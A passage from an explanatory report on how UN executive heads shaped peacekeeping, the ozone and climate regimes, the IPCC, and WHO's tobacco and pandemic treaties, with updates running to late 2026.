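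Hammarskjöld told the Council that he would follow the principles of his study, but this time there was no line between two armies. The prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, wanted the UN to end Katanga's secession. Hammarskjöld refused to take sides in an internal conflict, so Lumumba obtained aircraft and trucks from the Soviet Union. In September President Joseph Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba. UN officials closed the airports and the capital's radio station to keep order, which hurt Lumumba more because Kasavubu could broadcast from the country across the river. The UN could not avoid favouring one side, since leaving Katanga alone also helped the secessionists.

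On 23 September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the General Assembly that the Secretary-General be replaced by three people representing the Western, socialist and neutral states. The proposal had little chance, because amending the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Many newly independent states also backed Hammarskjöld, who said he would stay as long as they wished. But after Lumumba's murder in January 1961, the Soviet government declared that it would no longer recognize Hammarskjöld as Secretary-General.

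In February 1961 the Council itself changed the rules, allowing the force to use arms, as a last resort, to prevent civil war. Hammarskjöld died that September when his plane crashed on the way to ceasefire talks with Katanga's leader. His successor, the Burmese diplomat U Thant, oversaw fighting that the 1958 study would not have permitted and that ended the secession in January 1963.

The Council's first resolution had left most of the hard choices to Hammarskjöld. In a 1962 article that Cox quotes in *The Executive Head*, the political scientist Leland Goodrich warned governments against giving a Secretary-General "responsibilities beyond his powers" that expose the office to political attack.

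### Implied powers and the refusal to pay

Hammarskjöld's second Suez report had left funding largely open. Contributing states would pay for their soldiers' salaries and equipment, and the UN would cover the rest outside its normal budget. The Soviet Union and its allies refused to pay for the force, arguing that the invaders should. France joined them in refusing to pay for the Congo operation, whose yearly cost soon exceeded the UN's regular budget. A CIA paper written after Hammarskjöld's death described the Suez force as still operating but "seriously hampered" by members' reluctance to supply men and money.

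In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 lets the Assembly divide among members. The request also raised the larger question of whether the UN could run such operations at all.

Under the Court's existing doctrine of implied powers, an organization has the powers it needs to do the jobs its founding treaty gives it, even if the treaty does not list them. The Court had applied it in 1949, after assassins killed a UN mediator in Jerusalem. The Charter does not mention a right to claim damages from a government, but the Court found that the UN had one "by necessary implication", since it could not send people on dangerous missions without being able to protect them.

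In July 1962 the Court decided by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the Organization. It reasoned that the Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive, and that the Charter reserves only coercive action to the Council. The Suez force operated with Egypt's consent, so it was not coercive. The Court also presumes that the UN acts within its powers when it does something appropriate to one of its stated purposes. On the Congo, the Court noted that the Council and the Assembly had repeatedly reviewed and approved the Secretary-General's actions.

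That last step limits what an executive head can take from the doctrine. Implied powers belong to the organization, and Hammarskjöld's improvisations were protected because governments had approved them. The presumption also has a weakness, since no court routinely reviews the UN's decisions and a majority of members can therefore in effect widen its powers. The French and Soviet judges were among the five who dissented.

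The opinion was advisory, and the two governments still did not pay. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its Assembly vote under Article 19, and France soon would. The United States insisted on the penalty, so the Assembly avoided a showdown by holding almost its whole 1964–65 session without formal votes. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting, but reserved the same right to withhold money from operations it disliked.

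Governments then tightened their control over peacekeeping. Since the early 1960s the Security Council, where the permanent members hold vetoes, has authorized the new missions. In 1973 the General Assembly adopted a special scale for sharing the cost of a second force in Sinai, under which the permanent members pay more than their usual share. Most missions since then have used such a scale.

### Egypt withdraws its consent

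The original force kept the border quiet for ten years. On 16 May 1967 an Egyptian general told its commander to pull troops back, and Egyptian soldiers soon moved into some UN posts. U Thant asked Israel to take the force on its side of the line, and Israel refused. India and Yugoslavia decided to bring their contingents home whatever he did. On 18 May Egypt formally demanded that the force leave, and Thant agreed. Nasser then closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. War broke out on 5 June, and 15 UN soldiers who were waiting to go home died in the fighting.

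Thant's critics thought he had given in too fast. Hammarskjöld's study had said that if either side wanted to end the arrangement early, the two should exchange views. The discussions lasted two days. Thant could use Hammarskjöld's good-faith formula to make Egypt explain its decision, but not to delay it. He could have taken the matter to the Security Council under Article 99 but expected the superpowers to deadlock. *Report of the Secretary-General on UNEF Withdrawal* (Thant, 1967) gave the Assembly his reasons. He had only 3,378 soldiers, armed for self-defence, on the territory of a government that wanted them gone.

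### Peacekeeping in 2026

The UN authorized more than 71 peacekeeping missions between 1948 and 2023, according to CNN's *United Nations Attacks Fast Facts*. Only about 13 of them began in the first four decades. After the Cold War, the Security Council authorized 20 missions between 1989 and 1994, and the number of peacekeepers rose from 11,000 to 75,000, according to a United Nations history page. The last large new mission went to the Central African Republic in 2014.

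Peacekeeping has since shrunk. UN Peacekeeping's *Peacekeeping factsheet* listed eleven operations in early October 2026. The mission in Western Sahara closed on 31 October, after 35 years, and the 7,500 troops in Lebanon are due to stop work at the end of December, which will leave nine operations. According to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026), the Western Sahara mission ended after Russia vetoed a US draft that would have reshaped it and Russia's own draft for a one-year extension failed to get the nine votes it needed.

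Peacekeeping is also short of money. A United Nations fact sheet put its budget at about $7.06 billion in 2014. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the Assembly approved $5.1 billion in July 2026, 10 percent less than the year before. *UN peacekeeping in crisis* (Adebajo, 2026), a commentary sharply critical of the Trump administration, says that the United States owes $2.9 billion for peacekeeping, part of a wider UN cash shortage. The number of uniformed peacekeepers fell from 60,081 in June 2024 to 44,208 in June 2026.

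Governments have still not abandoned UN peacekeeping. The United States had doubts about the mission in the Central African Republic, but on 12 November the Security Council unanimously renewed it for a year and cut its military ceiling by 2,046 to 12,000, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026). The United States has also backed a force against gangs in Haiti and a stabilization force in Gaza. Neither is a UN peacekeeping mission, and both look more like the arrangement Hammarskjöld set aside in 1956, in which the UN leaves a group of countries to run the force.

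Peacekeeping does well on the five questions as a practice, though a Council vote can end any single mission. Missions have a legal basis in Council resolutions, and the practice has outlasted Hammarskjöld by 65 years. Its funding comes from governments that sometimes refuse to pay. The most powerful states take part by authorizing the missions, and they owe the largest shares of the cost. Whether anyone would act differently without peacekeeping varies by place. The 1967 war followed within weeks of the peacekeepers' withdrawal, but Egypt's decision to confront Israel may explain both. In Lebanon, the president and prime minister have told the UN's peacekeeping chief that they fear a "security vacuum" when the troops leave.

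### Did Hammarskjöld create peacekeeping?

The case against crediting Hammarskjöld with peacekeeping starts with the great powers. In 1956 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted Britain and France out of Egypt. The United States wrote the ceasefire resolution, helped to fly in the troops, and withheld support for the falling pound until Britain agreed to leave. The Soviet delegate said that his country thought the force illegal and had abstained only in the hope of stopping the attack on Egypt. Britain and France needed a respectable way out. Nobody who could have blocked the force had a strong reason to. UN observers had also been monitoring ceasefires in the Middle East and Kashmir since the late 1940s, before Hammarskjöld took office, although they were unarmed.

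The Congo is close to a controlled comparison because Hammarskjöld held the same office under the same rules as before, yet his method broke down once the superpowers fell out. The jump in missions after 1988 also followed a change in relations between the great powers, under other Secretaries-General.

Agreement on having a force did not settle what kind it would be. The Korean model was available in 1956, but the Assembly could choose between designs only in theory, because it voted on Hammarskjöld's reports within hours or a day of receiving them. Host consent and the ban on great-power troops were close to unavoidable, and another Secretary-General would probably have ended up with both, since no country would have hosted the force without a right of consent and neither superpower wanted the other's soldiers on the canal. The UN command and the good-faith agreement with Egypt owed more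 to Hammarskjöld personally.

The 1958 study is the strongest evidence for Hammarskjöld's influence, because he wrote it on his own initiative. The UN still names consent, impartiality and limited use of force as its basic principles of peacekeeping, though it now allows troops to use force to defend their mandate as well as themselves. Without the study, governments might well have sent other forces in later crises, but they would have had to argue over the terms from scratch each time.

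## How heads turned scientific findings into treaties: ozone and climate

Hammarskjöld wrote his rules for peacekeeping during a war, when governments had little time to write their own. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose staff drew up the Caribbean plan, first had to convince governments that they had a problem. He ran UNEP from 1975 to 1992, according to an obituary on the site of AFED, an Arab environmental organization. That is about twice as long as most heads serve, and he used the time to try twice to turn scientific findings into a treaty. His work on the ozone layer led to a treaty that has nearly eliminated the main chemicals it covers. When he tried the same method on climate, governments set up a panel to study the problem, then moved the treaty negotiations out of his control.

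### A treaty without limits

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying this ozone. Industry disputed the finding. Tolba first had scientists from different countries assess the evidence together. According to *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the treaties, UNEP had a World Plan of Action on ozone from 1977, and its Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer began to issue bulletins on the science.

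In 1981 the governments on UNEP's Governing Council set up a group to negotiate a treaty. Tolba's staff wrote the first text, the *Draft Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, with Commentary* (1982), which has "Text prepared by the UNEP secretariat" on its cover. The plan was for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves specific limits to later agreements called protocols.

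The Nordic governments proposed limits on CFCs in 1983, but the negotiating group could not agree on any. Its final report to governments, in the UNEP archive, presents a finished draft convention and includes a draft protocol on CFCs only as an annex. On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information. Tolba later called it "a non-committing treaty". But governments asked UNEP to keep negotiating towards a binding one.

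### Closed meetings and Tolba's figures

Tolba described the next two years in UNEP's *Protecting our atmosphere for generations to come* (2012), an anniversary booklet. By early 1987 the United States, Canada, Sweden, Norway and Finland supported his proposal to end the production and use of CFCs by the end of 2000. The European Economic Community, Japan and the Soviet Union would not accept any cut. Developing countries used very few CFCs and saw no reason to act.

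Tolba dealt with these groups separately. He persuaded rich countries to let developing ones comply ten years late, which removed about three-quarters of the world's countries from the dispute. He talked informally with each objecting government to find out what it needed. He also invited chemical company executives to private meetings. The Americans told him they were one to two years from having CFC substitutes, and he passed this on to the Europeans with the Americans in the room. European firms that had hoped to keep selling CFCs now had to think about losing customers to American competitors. He wrote that both sides then agreed to halve production and use by 2000.

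This is a memoir, written 25 years later by the man it presents most favorably, and it misdates the Vienna Convention to 1984. But UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July, two months before the final conference, supports its main point. According to a footnote, the Executive Director inserted every figure in the article on cuts after informal consultations in Brussels on 29 and 30 June. A group of lawyers had supplied only the article's structure.

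The same draft shows that the talks were less orderly than Tolba remembered. In his account, the concession to developing countries came first, with a threshold of 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. But in July the threshold was still either 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms and the delay either five or ten years, and the lawyers noted that substantive work on the article was unfinished. So governments settled on the more generous terms only in the last two months.

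| Date | Text | Cut in CFCs for richer countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1987 | Tolba's proposal | 20 percent every two years from 1991, ending in a full phase-out by 2000 |
| July 1987 | Draft protocol with Tolba's figures | Freeze at 1986 levels one year after the protocol takes effect, 20 percent after four years, 50 percent after eight or ten |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | 50 percent by the end of the century |
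| 1990 | London meeting | 100 percent by 2000 |

Tolba's July figures were a compromise between his own proposal and the refusal of the Europeans, Japanese and Soviets to cut at all. He was estimating what governments would accept, which is the skill Cox thought made a good head.

The conference opened in Montreal on 14 September 1987 and was to last three days. Tolba immediately asked for an adjournment to continue his private talks. These ran into the second day, and reporters began to predict failure. He reached agreement that afternoon and told the ministers at the mayor's reception. They adopted the protocol the next morning.

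### Rules that could tighten, and money

The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, only 15 months later. It needed ratification by countries that accounted for about two-thirds of the world's CFCs, and Tolba kept in regular contact with the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and with European ministers until their governments ratified the protocol.

The most unusual feature of the Montreal Protocol is that some changes to it bind every party without ratification. These changes, called adjustments, alter the size or date of a cut in a chemical already on the list. This goes further than WHO's power to adopt regulations, because no party can opt out of an adjustment. Amendments, which can add new chemicals or duties, bind only the countries that ratify them, and ratification can take years. By the end of July 1993, only 65 parties had ratified the amendment that governments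 adopted in London in 1990, according to a United Nations handbook (1993).

The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from them, so a producing country that refused to sign would lose most of its export market.

Penalties were not enough to bring in China and India, which had not joined when the parties first met in Helsinki in 1989. They led developing countries in demanding a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. Rich countries opposed it. Tolba proposed that UNEP work out a mechanism for financial help. His proposal committed nobody to pay, and governments accepted it. A study of China, India, Egypt and other countries then put the cost at about $3 billion over ten years. In London in 1990, after closed talks between Tolba, the British environment secretary and the heads of delegations, governments set up an interim fund for three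 years. It could grow by up to $80 million if China and India joined. Its committee has 14 seats, split equally between rich and poor countries.

By 2012 the fund had approved more than $2.8 billion for over 6,800 projects, and the protocol had 197 parties, more than any other treaty. Developing countries that received the money had eliminated more than 98 percent of their production and use of the controlled chemicals, apart from a group of CFC substitutes with a later deadline. CFCs also trap heat, so the cuts slowed global warming. Molina and Durwood Zaelke, a lawyer, estimated in the same booklet that the protocol had done between five and twenty times as much for the climate as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty meant to limit global warming.

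The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2012 UNEP expected it to return to its pre-1980 state by the middle of the century. The parties' 2022 scientific assessment projected recovery by about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, assuming that countries keep to the rules.

The Montreal Protocol does better on the five questions than peacekeeping does. It has its own legal basis and fund, it has lasted more than thirty years since Tolba left office, and every major producer takes part. Some doubt remains on the counterfactual question, because American firms were about to sell substitutes anyway. But without the rules, CFCs would have stayed on the market wherever they were cheaper, and nobody would have paid for poorer countries to change.

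### What Tolba did not control

The US government was pushing in the same direction as Tolba and had more leverage. Consumers in the United States, Canada and Europe had boycotted spray cans in the 1970s and national laws had followed, so American firms already worked under limits that many of their competitors did not face. In an oral history kept by ADST, an American association that interviews former diplomats, an official from the US trade office recalls being the chief US negotiator for the article on cuts and handling the articles on trade and developing countries. Tolba's figures went into the article on cuts, which Washington was also negotiating line by line.

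Tolba had no influence over when industry would find substitutes either. In 1987 he could report that American firms were close to finding them. By 1990 British and French firms were on course to have substitutes at about the same time as the Americans, and the governments that had refused a full phase-out three years earlier accepted one.

The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica came by chance for UNEP. British scientists published it in May 1985, two months after governments had signed a convention that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Molina and Zaelke thought the discovery helped galvanize political action. Tolba leaves it out of his own account and attributes public alarm to a 1987 report that ultraviolet radiation could weaken the immune system, which appeared when people were frightened of HIV.

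A treaty with some limits on CFCs was therefore likely once the Americans wanted one. Tolba's influence is clearest in the size of the first cut, the speed of the agreement and, above all, the fund, which the United States and other rich countries had opposed. But China and India could also bargain for the fund, because their future use of CFCs would have undone everyone else's cuts.

### Climate: from Villach to an advisory group

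Tolba was already working on climate during the ozone talks. UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the non-governmental International Council of Scientific Unions held workshops at Villach in Austria in 1980, 1983 and 1985. UNEP paid for research in Stockholm that informed the workshops. In 1985 the scientists at Villach agreed that the world would warm more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history, and called on policymakers to start examining responses with them.

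Tolba thought he could repeat the success on ozone with climate, according to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), which draws partly on correspondence with those involved. UNEP's planning document for 1985 already called for a climate convention, and Tolba wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging the United States to act.

In July 1986 the three sponsors of the Villach conference set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with two members from each. One of the six, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later said that it had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to any government, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies, and one observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three sponsors. Another member raised money from an American foundation for two workshops in 1987, where participants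 proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Governments had not asked for this limit and ignored it. Agrawala doubts that the science could support it, and argues that scientists were not qualified to decide how much warming is tolerable, because that is a value judgment.

### Why the United States wanted governments inside

In 1985 the United States opposed any new international body on climate. By 1987 it was proposing one. *The Making of Global Governance* points out that the president and the head of UNEP were the same in both years. Tolba's letter helps explain the shift, because it forced American agencies that disagreed to write a common answer.

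The Department of Energy objected to Villach because its report was "not prepared by government officials". The department was preparing its own climate assessment and had been competing with Villach for scientists, so Agrawala suspects that professional rivalry played a part. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive action. The EPA and the State Department were open to a convention but wanted governments to settle the scientific disputes first. An intergovernmental panel, whose members are states, suited all of them because officials would take part, the White House would gain time, and the agencies open to a convention would have a first step towards one.

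The plan also limited Tolba. During the ozone talks he had alienated several Latin American allies of the United States, and Washington did not want him to run climate the same way, so it proposed that WMO and UNEP sponsor the panel jointly. The United States had already tried to restrain his staff over the Caribbean. Agrawala adds that WMO reportedly wanted to stop him from "capturing" the subject too. According to the book chapter *Origin and Design* (2022), another likely motive was to control any discussion of cutting emissions, since governments had no other political body in which to hold it.

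WMO's Executive Council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" in June 1987. N. Sundararaman, an American government scientist on loan to WMO, helped draft the resolution, so it is hard to say whether a government or a secretariat wrote it. The United States never formally sent its detailed plan to WMO, partly because its representative there disliked the idea. Instead, WMO's Secretary-General sent governments a slightly changed version of the plan in March 1988.

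The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met that November, with Bolin as chair. Malta had asked in the General Assembly for the panel to also cover the legal elements of a possible convention, which raised the question of whether it needed five working groups. In his opening speech Tolba suggested three, on the science, the effects and the possible responses, and most delegations agreed. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States each chaired one group, under a deal made beforehand.

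WMO's governments asked for the panel a year before the two events to which people often trace it, the hot summer of 1988 and a conference in Toronto that June, which called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Agrawala names Tolba's activism as one of the panel's triggers, along with American dissatisfaction with the advisory group and the split among US agencies. An executive head thus got a powerful government to do something it had refused to do, although the result was a study rather than the treaty he had asked for.

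### Why Washington could not control the panel

At first the intergovernmental design served the United States well. The country chaired the working group on responses and, according to *Origin and Design*, reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that no further action was urgent.

Its influence over the scientific findings was weaker. Scientists write the reports over about two years, and experts and governments from many countries review the drafts before a plenary approves them. Every government can see when another presses for changes to the text. This process checked pressure to overstate warming as well as pressure to understate it. The Clinton administration, which wanted action on climate, tried to restrict a summary to the upper half of the predicted temperature range, and the scientists prevented it.

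The chair was also hard to control. In 2002 the United States wanted to replace Robert Watson, an American scientist who was eligible for a second term and popular with other governments. Lobbyists for the fossil fuel industry and others close to the White House complained that he had not softened the tone of the reports. President George W. Bush refused to nominate him and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian economist, which led to the panel's first contested vote over a sitting chair. Pachauri won and declared that he was no "toady" of the United States. Although the United States had helped to replace Watson, the new chair answered to the same plenary and relied on the same scientists.

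*The Making of Global Governance* cites the panel's funding as another reason. UNEP and WMO provide part of it, so a threat to withhold American contributions is weaker than it would be elsewhere. This argument was more convincing in 2014, when the book appeared, than it is now.

### The Assembly takes the treaty talks

In December 1989 the General Assembly still backed UNEP and WMO in preparing negotiations on a climate convention. A year later, in resolution 45/212 of 21 December 1990, it set up a single negotiating process under its own authority and gave the two agencies a supporting role. The French diplomat Jean Ripert chaired the talks, which had their own secretariat in Geneva.

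Developing countries pressed for the change. They saw a treaty that might restrict energy use as a matter of economic development, and they did not want environment ministries and weather services to settle it. UNEP's Governing Council had 58 member governments, far fewer than the Assembly. Developing countries had also had little part in the science. Most of the experts at Villach had come from rich countries, and Bolin warned in the 1980s that developing countries would not trust assessments made without them. The only existing forum for discussing responses was a working group with an American chair.

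Ozone had involved a few chemicals made by a small number of companies, but climate involved the energy supply of every economy. Once governments understood this, they took charge of the talks themselves. Tolba's reputation with some governments may have made that decision easier, but a more tactful head of UNEP would probably have lost control of them too.

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992. Like the Vienna Convention, it set general duties and no binding cuts. Tolba had asked for this kind of treaty in 1985, but it came from a forum he did not run. The IPCC, whose creation he had helped to prompt, made the treaty easier to reach. Ripert told Agrawala that working in the IPCC had taught many government officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate.

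### Four steps and what each one needs

Tolba's method had four steps, and climate shows where each can fail.

| Step | What it needs | Ozone | Climate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assemble experts | Money, and governments that will listen to them | Coordinating committee from 1977 | Six advisers without a budget, 1986 |
| Get an agreed finding | Authors whom sceptical ministries cannot dismiss | Regular reports on the ozone layer | Villach, 1985, which the US Department of Energy rejected |
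| Offer a framework | Influential governments already in favour | Vienna, 1985 | Refused in 1985, agreed in 1992 |
| Add limits | Affordable alternatives, and help for those who cannot pay | Montreal, 1987 | Kyoto, 1997, which the United States never ratified |

European and North American governments had used this sequence for acid rain before Tolba did, adopting a convention in 1979 and setting limits later.

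Ozone and climate make a useful comparison because the same agency head promoted both treaties in 1985. Agrawala thinks the scientific case on climate was then at least as strong as the case on ozone had been at Vienna, and stronger than the case on acid rain in 1979. But unlike ozone and acid rain, climate had no group of influential governments that wanted a treaty before negotiations began. Better evidence from Villach would probably not have created such a group, because acting on climate was expected to cost so much more.

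Whether a panel's members are individual scientists or governments also matters. Individual scientists can work quickly, but a ministry that dislikes their findings can ignore them, as happened with those from Villach. The UN's new AI panel also consists of individuals. Governments find it harder to disown the findings of a panel they belong to, but they can delay its work.

### The climate panel at the end of 2026

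By 2022 the IPCC had produced six full assessments, each a summary of climate science that governments had approved. It is now working on a seventh, which may be late because of the way the panel was designed.

The United States has left the IPCC. It was reportedly already staying away from a session in China in February 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that it would withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the IPCC and the climate convention, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). By March the withdrawal had put the panel's budget under heavy pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). Contributions from UNEP and WMO had not protected it from the loss of a large donor.

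The remaining governments disagree about when to publish the new assessment. Many want all three parts ready for the second regular review of global progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which ends at a summit in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for the parts on effects and on cutting emissions to come out afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Supporters of the later date argue that experts need more time. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years, and describes one side's fear of "politicising" the science to fit a diplomatic calendar. An envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty".

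The panel decides by consensus, so a few governments can block a date that most others want. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on a date. Bomzan reports that delegates had narrowed seven options to four, with the last part due between September 2028 and July 2029. They also failed to agree on a budget, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session.

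The IPCC has done well on the five questions for most of its history. It rests on decisions of two UN organizations, it has outlasted its founders, and climate negotiators rely on its reports. Losing the United States, which designed it, weakens both its funding and the participation of powerful states. Its work would still be missed, since governments would hardly be fighting over when its reports are published if the reports made no difference.

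A virtual session in early December removed the immediate danger. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea had said in April that the reports could be ready for the 2028 review only if governments fixed the dates before the end of 2026, so by his reckoning they will probably miss it. He called the December agreement an encouraging sign of resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the official announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the panel can continue only "under very difficult conditions".

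## Writing the text governments then adopt: tobacco, pandemics, trade, nuclear inspection and sovereign debt

Tolba's boldest move on ozone was to write the percentages into the draft himself when governments could not agree on any. Other executive heads have gone further, having their staff write most of an agreement. They seldom need a new mandate for this, because delegates need a draft to work from and producing one is the secretariat's job.

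### What the drafter gains

Once delegates have a draft, they argue about its clauses instead of each setting out what their government wants. A government that dislikes a clause must propose other wording and find allies for it, and the clauses nobody attacks stay in. A draft also makes a deadline credible, because ministers can finish a text in a few nights but can't write one in that time. And it helps ministers defend concessions at home, since a minister can more easily tell farmers that an international official proposed a cut than that a rival government forced it.

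A small example shows how much influence a drafter can have. Suppose that possible agreements lie on a line, with no agreement at 0 and stricter rules further along, and that three governments have ideal rules at 2, 4 and 7. Each judges an outcome by its distance from its ideal, so the most reluctant government will accept anything up to 4. If all three must consent, a drafter who favours strict rules can write a text just short of 4. The reluctant government would like something weaker, but the other two have no reason to help it, and it gains nothing by walking out. If it had drafted the text, it would have chosen 2, and the others would have preferred that to no agreement. The drafter can therefore choose the outcome, but only within a range that the governments' preferences set. If the two keener governments can go ahead alone, the upper limit rises to 8, but the agreement no longer covers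 the third.

Secretariats rarely admit to steering a text, but some officials did so in interviews for *How do international bureaucrats affect policy outputs?* (Ege, Bauer and Wagner, 2021). For WHO's 2013 action plan on cancer, heart disease and other noncommunicable diseases, WHO staff asked a senior Norwegian health official to chair a three-day meeting in November 2012. They prepared him for about a week and agreed with him to aim for at least half of their 20 proposed targets. Governments accepted nine. A WHO official said that this "would have never happened" without the staff's choice of chair, and that staff must always say in public that member states are in charge.

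The International Labour Office (ILO) was more careful, because employers and trade unions both sit in its governing bodies and watch for bias. One official insisted that staff only write down what they hear, but admitted that they had pushed for a key paragraph in a 2016 resolution on working conditions in global supply chains. Staff also got the resolution to include a request to review the ILO's own standards, which employers had opposed including. Employers accepted the resolution but then resisted any meaningful action under it, so the follow-up stalled.

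These officials had some reason to exaggerate their importance, and Ege and colleagues picked their two cases because they expected to find influence in them. The interviews are good evidence of how steering works, but not of how often it happens.

### Tobacco: WHO's first treaty

The idea of a tobacco treaty came from outside WHO. WHO had held the power to make treaties since 1948 but had never used it. Allyn Taylor, an American lawyer, proposed that it do so, and in 1993 she and another American lawyer, Ruth Roemer, decided to apply her proposal to tobacco. They co-wrote an account of this, *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2005). Some WHO officials resisted at first, but in 1996 the Health Assembly voted to develop a framework convention.

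Little followed until Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, became Director-General in July 1998. According to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*, she made tobacco and malaria her main priorities and gave the tobacco work to a special unit, the Tobacco Free Initiative. Successful lawsuits against cigarette companies in the United States and new estimates of deaths from smoking encouraged her. In May 1999 the Assembly voted to speed up the talks. An inquiry she commissioned documented in 2000 how tobacco companies had worked to undermine WHO.

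The successive drafts of the treaty came from the two Brazilian ambassadors who chaired the negotiations in turn, not from Brundtland, whose staff supplied evidence and support. The Assembly adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control unanimously on 21 May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. Governments that join must require health warnings on at least 30 percent of the main faces of a cigarette pack within three years and, where their constitutions allow, ban tobacco advertising within five. The convention has 182 parties, which cover 90 percent of the world's people, according to *Leveraging data and policy interventions to strengthen tobacco control*. The United States signed it in 2004 but never ratified it, and Indonesia, one of the largest cigarette markets, did not sign.

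Researchers disagree about how much the treaty has reduced smoking. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) studied cigarette sales in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015. Consumption per adult was already falling before 2003, and the study found no significant change in the pace afterwards. Counting instead from the start of negotiations, or from the year each country became bound, did not change the result.

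Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, looked instead at people under 25, the ages at which most smokers start. They projected forward the earlier smoking trend in each group of countries and compared it with actual smoking in the ten years after ratification. Across 170 countries, they found 24 million fewer young smokers than the trend implied. The margin of error is very wide, from 0.4 million to 47.6 million.

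| Countries | Share of under-25s who smoke, ten years after ratification, compared with the earlier trend |
| --- | --- |
| 170 countries, without China | 7.5 percent lower |
| 23 that also raised tobacco taxes sharply | 21.8 percent lower |
| 137 with small tax rises or none | 7.1 percent lower |
| High-income | 11.5 percent higher |
| Low-income | 36.8 percent lower |

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things, since a fall in new smokers takes decades to show up in total sales. But they also conflict on where the treaty worked. Hoffman and colleagues found that consumption fell below their forecast in rich countries and rose above it in poorer ones, nearly the reverse of the pattern among young people. Neither method can fully separate the treaty's effects from those of national policies that governments might have adopted anyway. The tax figures suggest the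 treaty helped governments that meant to act. In China, where state-owned companies sell most of the tobacco, smoking among under-25s rose from 10.7 to 13.1 percent in the decade after ratification.

Brundtland's contribution is easier to see than the treaty's effect. Her predecessor, Hiroshi Nakajima, had the same formal powers, and the Assembly voted for a convention during his tenure, but two years passed without serious negotiation. Brundtland also had better luck, because the lawsuits had weakened the industry in the meantime.

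### Pandemics: an agreement that nobody can sign yet

WHO's second treaty under the same power also began with someone other than its Director-General. Chile proposed a pandemic treaty in April 2020 (Wientzek and Seidler 2021, *Global conceptualisation of and advocacy for an international "Pandemic Treaty"*). Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, took up the idea late that year. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General since 2017, backed it at a WHO Executive Board meeting (Health Policy Watch, *WHO Proposes New "Pandemic Treaty" To Tighten Global Monitoring*). In March 2021 he, Michel and 24 national leaders published a joint article calling for the treaty. Fifty-nine countries then asked for a special session of the Health Assembly, which opened the negotiations that December.

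Governments controlled the drafting. A Bureau of six officials, from South Africa, the Netherlands, Brazil, Egypt, Thailand and Japan, led the talks. According to a WHO document posted by Four Paws (2023), an animal welfare organization, the Bureau would prepare the first full draft with the secretariat's support. Tedros could urge governments to agree and host the talks, and his staff could help with wording, but unlike Tolba, he did not choose the compromises.

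The talks missed their first deadline, in May 2024. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025), the second attempt neared its end in April 2025, when negotiators worked for 24 hours without a break and still could not agree whether companies should have to share manufacturing know-how. They settled it a few days later with a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed". The United States, which had announced it was leaving WHO, took no part in the final rounds, and some observers thought its absence helped.

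On 19 May 2025 Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a committee vote on the pandemic agreement, which passed with 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the Netherlands and Egypt among those that abstained, although their officials had sat on the Bureau. The Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

Tedros had campaigned for the new pandemic agreement, but governments included a clause that denies WHO's Director-General and staff any authority to change national law or to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

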